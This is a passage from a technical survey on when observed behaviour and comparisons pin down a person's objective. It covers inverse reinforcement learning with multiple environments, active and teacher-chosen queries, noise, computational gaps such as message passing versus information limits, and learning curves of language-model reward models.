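The comparison with physics is imperfect, because a physicist divides the world into laws and initial conditions to predict what will happen, including in experiments nobody has run, while Armstrong and Mindermann's learner can already predict everything the person would do. Calling some of that behaviour a mistake adds a judgement that no prediction can test. If no short program can derive these judgements from the behaviour, the true pair needs extra length to store them. Nobody has found such a program, which supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it.

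The theorem that any reward fits any behaviour therefore holds, but it is still unclear whether simplicity favours the wrong explanation. Even if the true pair were the simplest, that would give it only a fixed advantage. If reversing both parts took ten extra bits, the prior odds against the mirror image would be about 1,000 to one, which might be enough in practice. But no amount of observation would change those odds, because both explanations always predict the same behaviour.

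Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people want or how rational they are that it can't get from observation alone. People evidently share some of these, since they often agree on when someone is making a mistake. Even the weak assumption that people don't try to do badly by their own standards can help, because it excludes the mirror image. The limits that Kim and colleagues' method places on each demonstrator's shortfall are also normative assumptions.

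A stronger assumption about how well the commuter chooses leaves less ambiguity. When the app assumed that the commuter's choice of the 40-minute route was perfect, v lay between $0.30 and $0.40. If the choice may have wasted up to $1, the range is $0.20 to $0.50, and if it may have wasted up to $3, the range is zero to $0.70. Some ambiguity remains even if the app observes the commuter deciding, perfectly and at every possible price, whether to pay to save ten minutes. If the true value is $0.35 and the app still allows for mistakes of up to $1, it can never narrow v beyond the range $0.25 to $0.45.

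## Do new environments or better-chosen questions pin the objective down sooner?

When two rewards differ only by shaping, more demonstrations from the same environment can't distinguish them, but demonstrations from a second environment often can, if the demonstrator pursues the same reward in both. When enough comparisons would eventually identify the objective, choosing them well can reduce the number needed, sometimes enormously.

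### A second environment adds equations

Suppose a ring road has ten junctions, numbered clockwise. At each one, a driver can wait, drive one junction in either direction, or take an express lane two junctions clockwise. The driver has a discount factor of 0.8 and is slightly random, in the entropy-regularised sense. Unlimited demonstrations leave ten dimensions of the reward free, because a candidate still fits if it differs from the true reward by

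v(s) − 0.8 · v(s′),

where s is the current junction, s′ is the next one, and v gives each junction any number at all.

Now suppose the learner also watches a more patient driver, with the same reward but a discount factor of 8/9. A candidate that fits this driver must differ from the true reward by w(s) − (8/9) · w(s′), for some other set of numbers w. If a candidate fits both drivers, the two expressions are equal, which gives

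v(s) − w(s) = 0.8 · v(s′) − (8/9) · w(s′).

The left side depends only on s, so the right side must have the same value at every junction within one move of s. The driver can reach junctions 10, 1, 2 and 3 from junction 1, and junctions 1, 2, 3 and 4 from junction 2. These groups overlap all the way round the ring, so the right side has a single value k at all ten junctions. So v − w and 0.8v − (8/9)w both equal k at every junction. These two equations determine v and w, so v is the same at every junction. The only change that still fits both drivers is adding a constant to every reward, which no driver's choices could reveal. This reduces the ten free dimensions to one.

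A second environment can also add no information. Suppose half of the patient driver's moves fail and leave the car where it was, so that a move takes two attempts on average. The driver's extra patience exactly offsets this delay, because a discount factor of 8/9 per attempt equals 0.8 per successful move. Both drivers make the same choices under every possible reward, so all ten dimensions stay free. If only the discount factor or only the failure rate had changed, only one dimension would have stayed free.

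Cao and colleagues proved the general result that the behaviour of two experts with the same reward identifies it up to a constant if no other change to the reward fits both experts' behaviour. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails when shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second produces the same function.

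Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that a computer can easily check. For each action a, let Tₐ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, and let I be the identity matrix. Write the blocks

I − γ₁Tₐ (first environment) and I − γ₂Tₐ (second environment)

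side by side, and stack the results for all the actions. With n states, the matrix has 2n columns. The two experts identify the reward up to a constant if and only if its rank, the number of independent equations, is 2n − 1. For the ring road, the matrix has 40 rows and 20 columns. Its rank is 19 for the drivers who differ only in patience and 10 for the pair whose differences cancel, and the number of free dimensions is 20 minus the rank.

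This drop from ten dimensions to one is algebraic, unlike the statistical thresholds for random questions. It comes from giving the learner a different kind of data and can happen in a problem of any size. More observations in the same two environments improve the estimates of the drivers' choices but don't change the rank.

Two environments can satisfy the condition but require so much data that they are almost useless in practice. On the ring road, errors in the estimated choice probabilities produce errors in v that are inversely proportional to the gap between the discount factors. A gap of 0.01 instead of 0.1 makes the errors in v about ten times as large, so the learner needs about a hundred times as many observations for the same accuracy. Cao and colleagues note more generally that when the probabilities are estimated, the equations must be well conditioned, or far from repeating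 one another.

The learner may also have to estimate where actions lead, and tiny errors in those estimates can make the rank look complete when it isn't. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the matrix's second-smallest singular value to exceed a safety margin of ε · √(2k) · γ, where ε bounds the error in each transition table, k is the number of actions and γ is the larger discount factor. This singular value measures how close the equations are to losing another independent direction.

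### What no number of experts can reveal

If the drivers on the ring road can't wait or use the express lane, each move takes them to a neighbouring junction, so they alternate between odd and even junctions whatever they do. A bonus at every even junction then arrives on every second move and never affects a choice, so the drivers who differ in patience leave two dimensions of the objective undetermined instead of one.

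Rolland and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the state includes an *exogenous* variable, whose next value depends only on its present value. The weather is an example. If the commuter enjoys sunshine, their choice of route won't reveal it, because no route changes the weather. Adding any number of experts doesn't help, even if they live in different climates.

Such ambiguity is often harmless. Rolland and colleagues proved that every reward consistent with the observed experts gives optimal behaviour in a new environment if and only if observing an expert there would not rule out any more of these rewards. In one of their simulations, wind pushed an agent around a grid. After observing four experts who faced different wind patterns, the learner still couldn't identify the reward, but it could compute the best policy for a new wind pattern. Observing more experts didn't help.

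Another simulation, with 400 states, modelled a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. Two experts gave a rank of 552 rather than the 799 required, so 248 dimensions remained free. Even so, the remaining possible rewards all led to the same behaviour in a third environment with far more volatile productivity. When the learner could assume that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, the same two experts identified it exactly, including the constant.

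By contrast, 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and five actions all reached the required rank of 35. Random environments differ in almost every respect, so they make the rank requirement look easier to meet than it is in settings where some things can't be controlled.

The two-environment result also assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action. If it also depends on the next state, the earlier example with 10 states and 4 actions has 400 unknowns and at most 30 constraints per expert. The learner then needs at least 14 environments to determine the reward up to a constant.

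### Deadlines

A deadline can replace the second environment. With one move left, an expert considers only the immediate reward and the value of the final state. With two moves left, the reward from the second move matters too. How the expert's choices change as the deadline approaches shows how much of an action's value is immediate and how much comes later.

Cao and colleagues proved that one expert can then be enough, if the reward doesn't change over time and the learner already knows the value of ending in each state. In environments without chance, it is enough that the expert can wait at the starting point and has at least one more move than it needs to reach the farthest state. On the original ring road, every junction is within three moves of the start, so watching many four-move trips would identify the reward up to a constant.

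### Choosing which environments to watch

Unlike the learners discussed so far, the learner in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) can design its own environments. The paper assumes an expert who never errs and a reward that depends only on the state. The expert's behaviour then cannot reveal the reward's scale or any constant added to it, and the zero reward always fits. But a learner that can build any environment can recover everything else to any precision ε with on the order of log(d/ε) environments, where d is the number of states.

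The learner first finds the state with the highest reward through a knockout tournament. It pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair, which shows which of the two has the higher reward. The next environment pairs up the winners, and this repeats until one state is left. A similar tournament finds the state with the lowest reward. In every other state, the learner then offers a choice between staying and a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and to the worst state otherwise. The next environment lowers the probability of reaching the best state if the agent took the gamble, and raises it if the agent stayed. Each environment halves the range of possible rewards for all the states at once.

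With 100 states and a precision of 1% of the range, this takes about 20 environments. So few are enough because in each environment the agent answers yes-or-no questions about many states at once. In total it answers nearly 800 questions.

In practice, experimenters can usually change an environment only in limited ways. A psychologist can move the walls of a maze but can't make a mouse jump between corners. Even so, the psychologist can measure preferences by moving the walls. Suppose an agent has a discount factor of 0.8, and the walls put one reward 11 steps away and another 4 steps away. If the agent heads for the nearer reward, that reward must be worth at least 0.8^7, or about 21%, of the other.

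For a fixed menu of environments, Amin and Singh proposed a greedy rule that always picks the environment with the largest guaranteed reduction in the volume of the consistent set. They proved that the rule needs at most n · ln(V/ε) environments, where V is the initial volume, to come within ε of the reduction that the best plan with n environments could guarantee. If ε is 1% of V, for example, 46 environments are enough to come that close to the best ten-environment plan.

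In tests of the approach on 10 × 10 mazes with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing, the best estimate found from a single maze was still wrong by more than 5 on some square. Choosing further mazes to shrink the set of consistent rewards was reportedly effective in identifying the true ones. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the approach from recovering one reward to behaving well in new tasks.

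### At most one bit per answer

The learner can choose comparisons too, but it can't guarantee to identify one of M candidates with fewer than log₂ M answers. Each comparison divides the remaining candidates into two groups, and the answer eliminates one of them. Whichever comparison the learner chooses, the answer may leave the larger group, and so eliminate no more than half the candidates.

Identifying an objective with N weights of +1 or −1 takes at least N questions. Random questions need about 1.25N, so choosing them well can reduce the number by at most a fifth. Zhou (2019), in *Active online learning in the binary perceptron problem*, showed in simulations with up to 25 weights that N questions are enough if each one splits the remaining candidates evenly. This isn't practical for large N, because the learner would have to keep a list of all the remaining candidates. Two approximations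 that avoid the list needed 2.3N and 1.9N questions, more than the theoretical requirement for random ones.

Zhou's method uses simple logic and works much better, needing at most N + log₂ N questions when the number of weights, N, is odd. Suppose the tenant has 1,001 equally strong likes and dislikes, and compares two flats that differ in every feature. Swapping all the features between the flats would reverse the choice. If the learner swaps them one at a time, some single swap must reverse the choice, and a binary search finds that swap in about ten questions.

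The two flats are then as close to a tie as possible, with one more feature in favour of the chosen flat than against it. Swapping any single feature now reveals the tenant's taste for it. If the choice reverses, the feature counted in favour of the chosen flat; otherwise it counted against that flat. The learner identifies all the tenant's tastes in about 1,011 questions.

Zhou's method saves only about 240 answers over random comparisons, but the more important difference is that the learner progresses steadily. After the first ten questions, each answer settles one taste for certain, whereas with random comparisons the last 15% of the weights become correct all at once.

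### Continuous weights gain much more

For continuous objectives, choosing questions well saves more questions as the required precision increases. Suppose the commuter's value of a minute could initially be anywhere between zero and $1. If the navigation app asks about random prices, the range of possible values shrinks to an average width of 2/(n + 2) dollars after n answers, so narrowing it to one cent takes about 200 questions. If each question instead uses the midpoint of the remaining range, seven are enough.

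Random questions become less useful as the learner improves, because most of their answers follow from earlier ones. Once the interval is one cent wide, only about one random price in a hundred falls inside it. The same happens when there are many weights. When the remaining candidates are close together, most random comparisons distinguish hardly any of them, while a question that splits them evenly still removes half.

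Halving the error in each of d directions shrinks the volume of the consistent set by a factor of about 2^d, which takes about d questions if each one halves the volume. To reduce the error from 1% to 0.1%, the best possible learner needs about 400 more random comparisons per weight, but would need only about 3.3 more per weight if each comparison halved the volume.

One way to find good questions is *query by committee*, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky introduced in 1992. The learner picks several candidates at random from those consistent with the answers so far and asks questions on which they disagree. *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2011) explains that such questions tend to split the full set of consistent candidates into parts of similar size. The error then falls exponentially with the number of answers.

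Balcan and Long (2012), in *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions*, proved a similar result for a method that asks only about pairs that are nearly tied under its current estimate. Their theorem covers a broad family of distributions that includes the Gaussian. Reaching an error of ε with d weights takes on the order of d/ε answers if the questions are random, but roughly d · log(1/ε) if they are chosen this way. *Sample and Computationally Efficient Learning Algorithms under S-Concave Distributions* (2017) gives corresponding lower bounds for a broader family that includes fat-tailed distributions.

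The error falls quickly, but without a sharp threshold. Each answer removes about the same share of the remaining error, so reducing it from 10% to 1% takes about as many questions as reducing it from 1% to 0.1%.

These methods need questions close to any tie the learner wants to test, and such questions may not exist. The tenant can compare only flats that are on the market. *Large Deviations for the Perceptron Model and Consequences for Active Learning* (Cui, Saglietti and Zdeborová, 2019) studies a learner that must choose from a fixed pool of random questions. It uses the replica method to predict how small the consistent set can become for a given number of answers, and presents practical algorithms that come close to that limit. But no selection can reveal more than asking every question in the pool, so if the pool contains ten random comparisons per weight, the error can't fall below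 about 4%.

### Ranking items whose features are known

Knowing how items relate to one another can save far more comparisons than choosing questions well. The table shows the minimum number needed to find a person's ranking of 100 options, under different assumptions about what the learner knows.

| What the learner knows | Possible rankings | Minimum number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 10^158 | 525 |
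| The options' order along a line; the person has a favourite and likes options less the farther they are from it on either side | About 6 × 10^29 | 99 |
| The options' positions in a plane; the person prefers whichever is nearer to an ideal point | About 12 million | 24 |
| The options' positions on a line; the person prefers whichever is nearer to an ideal point | 4,951 | 13 |

*Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (Conitzer, 2014) shows that learners can get close to these limits for preferences along a line. With m options, the number of questions grows like m if the learner knows only their order, and like log m if it also knows their exact positions and the person ranks them by distance. If the person ranks them by distance but the learner doesn't know the positions, the number still grows like m, so the large saving depends on knowing the positions.

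Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, studied how to rank options with known positions in d dimensions. Their method adds options one at a time in random order and asks how each compares with those already ranked, skipping any comparison that earlier answers already settle. After k options, the chance that a comparison is still unsettled is on the order of 1/k², so the next option needs about 1/k questions on average. The total number of questions for n options is then proportional to d · log n. In simulations with 100 options and up to 100 dimensions, the method never needed more than twice the minimum number of questions.

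The method saves so much by skipping questions whose answers it can already infer, not by looking for especially informative ones. By contrast, a learner that picks pairs of the 100 options at random in two dimensions must ask about at least 3,500 of the 4,950 possible pairs to have an even chance of finding the exact ranking.

Much of this gap comes from requiring the exact ranking, since a random sample is likely to miss the few pairs that separate the true ranking from its closest rivals. Jamieson and Nowak show that correctly ranking m randomly chosen options is enough to order all the others with an expected share of wrong pairs of order d/m². Some rankings also take more questions than their average suggests. Even in a plane, some arrangements of n options have rankings that take at least n − 1 questions.

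### What a teacher could do

A teacher who already knows the objective can use fewer examples than any learner that has to search for it. Two comparisons are enough to show that a minute is worth between $0.34 and $0.36 to the commuter, who would pay $6.80 to save 20 minutes but not $7.20. An app that starts with a range of zero to $1 needs six questions to guarantee an interval that narrow. The log₂ M limit doesn't apply to the teacher, who can pick the examples that rule out the alternatives.

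In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2018) looked for the smallest set of demonstrations that teaches a task. When rewards are linear, a set of linear constraints defines which rewards make a policy optimal. Many of these constraints are redundant, so the teacher first removes those. Each demonstration establishes some of the remaining constraints, and the teacher repeatedly picks the one that establishes the most new ones. For a given number of demonstrations, this greedy method covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the constraints that the best choice would cover. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) proves that finding the smallest teaching set for a related kind of learner is NP-hard, so approximations like this are hard to avoid.

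On 9 × 9 grids with eight features, Brown and Niekum's method taught the task with an average of 17 examples, each pairing a state with the right action. The learner chose the wrong action in fewer than 1% of states. An earlier method, which picked demonstrations to shrink the volume of the consistent set, stopped after five to eight examples, and its learner chose the wrong action in 19% to 31% of states.

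The earlier method failed partly because volume can be misleading. If a teacher demonstrates two equally good actions in the same state, the weights must satisfy an exact equation. The set of consistent weights then has no thickness in one direction, so its volume is zero, even though it may still be wide in all the others.

Teaching sets also provide a benchmark for learners that choose their own questions. Brown and Niekum compared several ways for a learner to choose which state to see a demonstration from, using 100 random grids. Choosing the state where it was least certain of the right action ended up no better than choosing at random, but choosing the state where its current policy might lose the most came close to the teacher's choices.

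A learner that knows it has a teacher can infer more from the same examples, because a good teacher would probably have shown any other difference that mattered. Brown and Niekum built this reasoning into a learner, which then needed fewer demonstrations in a simulated ball-sorting task. The inference depends on the demonstrator trying to teach, and their learner has a setting for how strongly to assume this.

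### Noise takes back much of the gain

If each answer is independently wrong with probability p, the learner can repeat a question and take the majority answer. Jamieson and Nowak show that this multiplies the number of questions by about 1/(1 − 2p)² and a logarithmic factor. The first factor is 1.6 when 10% of answers are wrong and 25 when 40% are.

Repeating a comparison works only if the mistakes are independent. Someone who misjudges a pair of flats may well misjudge it the same way every time, and then no method can guarantee the exact ranking. Jamieson and Nowak's version for such errors checks a doubtful comparison by asking how other items rank against both members of the pair, and it guarantees only an approximate ranking.

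The problem is more serious under the Bradley–Terry model, where people make the most mistakes on nearly tied pairs, the ones that split the consistent set evenly. Balcan and Long's analysis extends to noise that keeps every error rate below some fixed level under 50%, but the Bradley–Terry error rate approaches 50% as a pair nears a tie.

For a given error in a candidate's predicted difference in reward, tied pairs provide the most evidence against the candidate, but even this evidence is proportional only to the square of the error. Unless the learner can keep finding questions where the same error in the weights produces a larger error in the prediction, even ideal questions improve the weights only at the 1/√m rate of random noisy answers. Choosing questions well can still reduce the number needed by a constant factor, but no longer exponentially.

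### The wrong features

Features that leave out something the person cares about cause errors that no choice of questions can remove. Jamieson and Nowak tested their method on human judgements of how similar 100 sounds were, after placing the sounds in two or three dimensions. Even with all the judgements available, the placement contradicted 23% of them in two dimensions and 21% in three. Their method asked for only 14.5% of the comparisons in two dimensions and 18.5% in three, and its rankings contradicted 31% and 29% of the judgements. The skipped questions account for only part of that error, and the rest comes from the placement.

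Efficient questioning can also hide the problem. Suppose the commuter hates tunnels, the toll road avoids one, and the app considers only time and money. If the app keeps asking about the midpoint, it will soon have a precise estimate of what a minute is worth to the commuter, but the estimate will be much too high because it includes the value of avoiding the tunnel. Every answer will fit the estimate, since the app never asks a question whose answer it can already predict from it. A few redundant questions, such as one about two routes without tunnels, could expose the mistake.

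## Can a learner find the objective once the data determine it?

Suppose a tenant has 1,000 yes-or-no tastes, and 1,300 error-free random comparisons leave only one set of tastes that fits. A learner could find it by checking every candidate, but there are about 10^301. A practical method's running time must grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of tastes, such as its square. Methods that fast often need more data than it takes to determine the answer.

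The problem arises when the learner has to work with random questions, and choosing the questions can avoid it. Zhou's method, for example, identified 1,001 tastes with about 1,011 comparisons and very little calculation.

### What message passing computes

When each weight is +1 or −1, random comparisons determine the objective once there are 1.249 per weight, but the best efficient method known to Barbier and colleagues needs 1.493 per weight. For 1,000 weights, that method needs 244 more comparisons.

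The method is a form of *message passing*. For each weight, it stores an average between −1 and +1, where 0.6, for example, means an 80% chance that the weight is +1. In each round, it uses these averages to predict the difference in score for every comparison and the uncertainty of that prediction. If the tenant chose the option predicted to score lower, the method shifts the averages towards values that would explain the choice. A correction term keeps an answer from reinforcing itself from one round to the next. The rounds continue until the averages settle.

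In a very large problem, the method's progress can be measured by the overlap between its averages and the true weights. A proven formula gives the overlap after each round from the overlap before it. The overlap starts at zero and rises until the formula returns the value it was given. With up to 1.249 answers per weight, the method has by then reached the best accuracy that any method could reach. Above 1.493, the overlap rises to one, every average goes to −1 or +1, and the method returns the true objective.

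Between the two values, the formula has a stopping point at the truth and another one short of it, and a learner that starts with no information reaches the worse one first. Solving the equations numerically gives these accuracies:

| Answers per weight | Weights that message passing gets right | New answers it predicts correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.249 | 90% | 81% |
| 1.4 | 93% | 85% |
| Just below 1.493 | 96% | nearly 90% |
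| Above 1.493 | 100% | 100% |

At 1.4 answers per weight, the method would reach the truth only if it started from an estimate with about 98% of the weights right. Otherwise it returns an average for each weight, and rounding these to −1 or +1 leaves about 70 of 1,000 weights wrong. Only one set of weights fits every answer, so the rounded set must contradict some answers. A learner that knows the answers contain no errors can therefore tell that it has failed, but not which weights are wrong.

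Barbier and colleagues tend to think that no efficient method works between 1.249 and 1.493, but nobody has proved this. Decades earlier, physicists had calculated the value 1.493 without connecting it to any algorithm. Others had speculated that methods based on random sampling would fail up to at least 1.628.

Finding *any* objective that fits all the answers can also be hard. Benedetti and colleagues note that algorithms stop finding one at a ratio somewhat below the point where the tenant's objective becomes the only one that fits. The objectives they find below that ratio are almost certainly not the tenant's.

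### How large the gap can be

There is no such gap for Gaussian weights, or for weights that are zero with some probability and Gaussian otherwise. In both cases, message passing reaches the best possible error at every sample ratio. This fits a pattern that *Statistical physics of inference* (2015) describes in its review of many such problems: computational difficulty accompanies a jump in the best achievable error, not a continuous transition.

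The gap is wider when answers give weaker hints about individual weights. Under the symmetric-door rule, where each answer is "large" or "small", one answer per weight is enough in principle to recover the weights, but message passing does no better than guessing until 1.36 answers per weight and needs 1.566 to recover them.

Benedetti and colleagues describe a more extreme rule for ±1 weights, in which a small advantage counts against an option and a large one counts in its favour. When the switch is at about 1.18 standard deviations of the score difference, the hints about single weights cancel exactly. Their replica calculations predict that message passing then does no better than guessing at any fixed number of answers per weight, even though some fixed number is enough to determine the weights. If the switch is 0.01 away from this value, message passing needs about 68 answers per weight.

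Ordinary comparisons don't cancel in this way. For the most preference-like of these models, an efficient method needs about 20% more data.

### Constraints that hide their solution

Planted constraints can produce a much larger gap. Its size depends on r, the smallest number of literals in a clause whose truth values together give information about the hidden solution. In standard planted 3-SAT, r is 1, because each literal is true 57% of the time. In not-all-equal SAT, a single literal gives no information, but two literals in a three-literal clause have the same truth value only a third of the time, so r is 2. If each clause gives the parity of three variables, the values of any two are random and independent, so r is 3.

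*Subsampled Power Iteration* (Feldman, Perkins and Vempala, 2014) gives an efficient algorithm that needs on the order of n^(r/2) · log n clauses for n variables when r is at least 2. About n · log n clauses are enough to determine the solution, whatever r is. If n is 10,000 and unknown constants are left out, about 92,000 clauses determine the solution. The algorithm needs about the same number when r is 2, but 9.2 million when r is 3 and 920 million when r is 4.

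The power r/2 comes from how often clauses overlap. The algorithm treats each clause as a link between one variable and a group of r − 1 others. Two clauses that share a group directly relate their remaining two variables. There are about n^(r−1) possible groups, so m clauses produce on the order of m²/n^(r−1) pairs that share one. Relating all n variables takes at least about n pairs, so m must be at least about n^(r/2). With fewer clauses, the links form only small, separate pieces. The algorithm starts from a random guess and repeatedly passes estimates back and forth along the links, using fresh clauses each time.

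A learner with more computing time can manage with fewer clauses. Basu, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Random Planted CSPs below the n^(k/2) Threshold*, prove that for r of at least 2, an algorithm with running time n^(O(ℓ)) succeeds with about

n · log n · (n/ℓ)^(r/2 − 1)

clauses, up to a constant that depends on the clause length. The designer chooses ℓ. A larger value reduces the number of clauses but increases the exponent of the running time. With n = 10,000 and r = 4, raising ℓ from 10 to 100 reduces the requirement from about 92 million clauses to 9.2 million, again leaving out constants. If the constant hidden in the exponent were one, the running time would rise from 10^40 steps to 10^400. Both are far out of reach, so the theorem mainly describes how data and time trade off as problems grow.

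The algorithm first finds an assignment that agrees with the hidden solution on almost every variable, then corrects the rest. Even if a small share of the clauses contradict the hidden solution, it finds an assignment that satisfies about as many clauses as the hidden solution does. Basu and colleagues note that researchers believe the same trade-off is the best possible for a related problem, certifying that random constraints have no solution. The evidence for this belief comes from proofs about restricted families of algorithms.

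### Isolated solutions

One proposed reason for these gaps is that the solutions are isolated, so a search that improves a candidate step by step can't reach them. With ±1 weights, even a candidate with one wrong weight contradicts some answers, while many candidates much farther from the truth contradict none. Reducing the number of contradictions therefore doesn't lead a search towards the truth.

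This isolation is called *strong freezing*. Gong and Li's October 2026 theorem covers every positive ratio of answers to weights, but it concerns random answers instead of answers from a teacher. With probability very close to one, all but a fraction of about e^(−c√n) of the solutions have no other solution within δn weight changes, where c and δ are positive constants that depend on that ratio. Physicists had predicted this since 1989, but earlier proofs covered only symmetric versions of the model.

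The proof starts from the same square-root argument that isolates the teacher. But that argument describes averages over question sets, and the average number of solutions is exponentially larger than the typical number. Gong and Li avoid this problem by letting the number of questions vary randomly, which provides enough independence to bound the share of solutions with a close neighbour without knowing how many solutions there are.

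Yet efficient algorithms find solutions in this model. *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (2024) proves that one such algorithm succeeds with up to 0.1 random answers per weight, although solutions exist up to 0.833. Physicists have suggested that such algorithms find rare solutions that lie in large, well-connected clusters.

Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) support this explanation in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*. An algorithm is *stable* if a slight change to the data changes its output only slightly. They prove that no stable algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability above about 84%, and that a stable algorithm that almost always finds a solution almost never finds an isolated one. The proof changes the questions slightly and considers the solutions near an old isolated one. If a stable algorithm reliably found isolated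 solutions, there would almost always be exactly one solution nearby after the change, and their inequality rules this out.

But isolation can't fully explain the gap between 1.249 and 1.493, because message passing finds the true objective above 1.493 even though it is isolated at every ratio. The theorem about stable algorithms doesn't rule this out, since it is about random answers, which carry no information about any particular solution. With enough answers from a teacher, which do carry such information, a learner can reach an isolated objective without searching its neighbourhood.

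### Easy problems that look hard

Noise-free parity questions also have isolated solutions, but a learner can solve them by Gaussian elimination, the school method of adding and subtracting equations. This method finds the 20 hidden values as soon as the answers determine them. The exception depends on the answers being noise-free. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, a combination of ten answers is right only about 55% of the time, and a combination of fifty is right about half the time, which is practically no better than guessing.

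The *overlap-gap property* means that any two near-optimal solutions are either very similar or very different, with none in between. In many random problems, it appears at about the point where known algorithms start to fail. *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* (Li and Schramm, 2024) shows that finding the shortest route between two points in a random network is an exception, and one that doesn't involve parity. Navigation apps routinely solve shortest-route problems, yet the paper proves that near-shortest routes in such a network are either the same or share very few links.

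Their example also shows a weakness in how researchers use the property, which rules out stable algorithms that succeed with extremely high probability, though an algorithm with a slightly lower success rate may still work. For some other problems, later work has extended the limits to algorithms that succeed with only constant probability.

### Limits for some algorithms

Nobody has proved that typical instances of any of these random problems are hard for every efficient algorithm, even assuming P ≠ NP (the standard conjecture that some problems have no efficient algorithm). Gamarnik (2025) makes this point about several random optimisation problems in *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel*.

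Researchers instead prove limits for particular families of algorithms. One such family is low-degree polynomials, which are sums of terms that each involve only a few pieces of data. Bresler and Huang (2021), in *The Algorithmic Phase Transition of Random k-SAT for Low Degree Polynomials*, show that this family includes message passing with a limited number of rounds and the best known efficient algorithm for random k-SAT with long clauses. That algorithm finds solutions up to about 2^k · (ln k)/k clauses per variable, and they prove that the whole family fails above about 4.9 times that density. If these formulas applied at k = 100, the algorithm would work up to about 7% of the satisfiability threshold, and the whole family would fail above about 33%.

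Many researchers took the failure of low-degree polynomials as evidence that every efficient algorithm would fail, at least when the problem is noisy and symmetric. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, July 2026) disproved the standard version of this conjecture. Mao constructed random networks in which the links in any small enough set look exactly like independent coin flips, so low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish these networks from purely random ones. A fast test can, by building a table from the links and checking whether its columns are independent. The test works even after a small fixed share of the links have been replaced with random ones.

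Mao built these networks as counterexamples to the conjecture, so the result doesn't suggest a faster method for ordinary comparisons or planted constraints. But a low-degree limit now needs other evidence to support it, such as decades of failed attempts to find a better algorithm. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025), a survey of the field, argues that such a limit can be useful even when a cleverer algorithm beats it. Many of the exceptions need data with almost no noise, so the low-degree limit may be more meaningful for realistic data.

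### What this means for trained reward models

If a reward is linear with real-valued weights and the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, gradient-based training can find the best-fitting weights whenever a finite best fit exists, because every local maximum of the likelihood is also a global maximum. If the objective is discrete, or the learner has to discover an unknown rule that combines the features, the data may determine the objective even though finding it takes too much computation.

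None of the theorems above covers training a large neural network by gradient descent. The closest case is Langevin dynamics, a version of gradient descent with added noise. Researchers have shown that it is stable in some of these problems, so the limits on stable algorithms apply to it there, but those limits don't automatically carry over to a network with many layers or to real preference data. There is a little experimental evidence from Barbier and colleagues, who trained a network with two hidden layers on the symmetric-door rule. The network learned the rule only approximately, and it needed considerably more data and many more iterations than message passing did.

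A trained model could therefore miss an objective that the feedback determines, and still fit the feedback so well that a designer might not notice. With 1,000 tastes and 1,300 error-free answers, only the true objective fits every answer, but roughly 10^8 candidates fit the first 1,200. A typical one has about 16% of the tastes wrong and contradicts about a quarter of the last 100 answers, so it fits about 98% of the feedback. A designer who thinks the answers may contain mistakes could easily attribute the other 2% to noise.

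A model can be wrong even when it fits all the feedback, if it allows objectives that the designer could have excluded. For example, a max-margin learner with real-valued weights fits all of 1,400 error-free answers but gets at least 22% of new comparisons wrong. Testing a model on new comparisons would reveal the error in both cases, but not whether the learner needed more answers, a better search or a narrower set of candidates.

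## Do reward models trained on human judgments show a threshold?

No published learning curve for a reward model shows a clear threshold. Most of the curves are smooth, but the experiments had other aims and could have missed a threshold. No study appears to measure the size of a reward model's consistent set, or to track how closely retrained models agree as comparisons accumulate.

A reward model for language is usually a pretrained language model whose last layer outputs a score instead of the next word. Developers train it on comparisons between answers, normally with the Bradley–Terry formula. Human labels are expensive, so many studies of data size replace the human labelers with a large existing reward model, the *gold model*, and treat its scores as the true objective.

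### Published learning curves

In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) ran more than 12,000 experiments with six language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts came from two public datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness, and gold models supplied the labels. To test the effect of data size, they trained reward models on 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 comparisons. Reward models that classified answers as preferred or rejected improved more consistently with data than Bradley–Terry models did. The paper reports no jump, but because each size was double the last, a sudden rise would look much like a steady one, and a threshold below 5,000 comparisons would not appear.

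Sun and colleagues also point out that each answer typically appears in only one comparison. If every answer had its own score, these comparisons would never connect the answers to one another. A reward model can learn from them only because answers share features, most of which it gets from pretraining. Nobody has a list of these features, so the number of answers per feature, which sets the threshold in the idealised models, is unknown.

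*Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of how information spreads between answers, treating all possible answers as a network. Each comparison links two answers, and similarities learned in pretraining link others. To judge two answers that nobody has compared, the reward model in effect follows a chain of links between them, and uncertainty builds up along the chain. The paper's bound on the average uncertainty falls as a power of the number of comparisons or more slowly, for example as a power of its logarithm, depending on how varied the task is. If it fell in inverse proportion to the logarithm, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would only halve it.

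These are upper bounds, so the actual uncertainty could still fall suddenly while staying below them. The experiments tested two ways of generating the answers, using about 20,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4 for each of three tasks. Language models trained with the proposed method, in which answers share their opening passages, won 65% of contests on average. This supports the method but doesn't show how uncertainty falls with more data.

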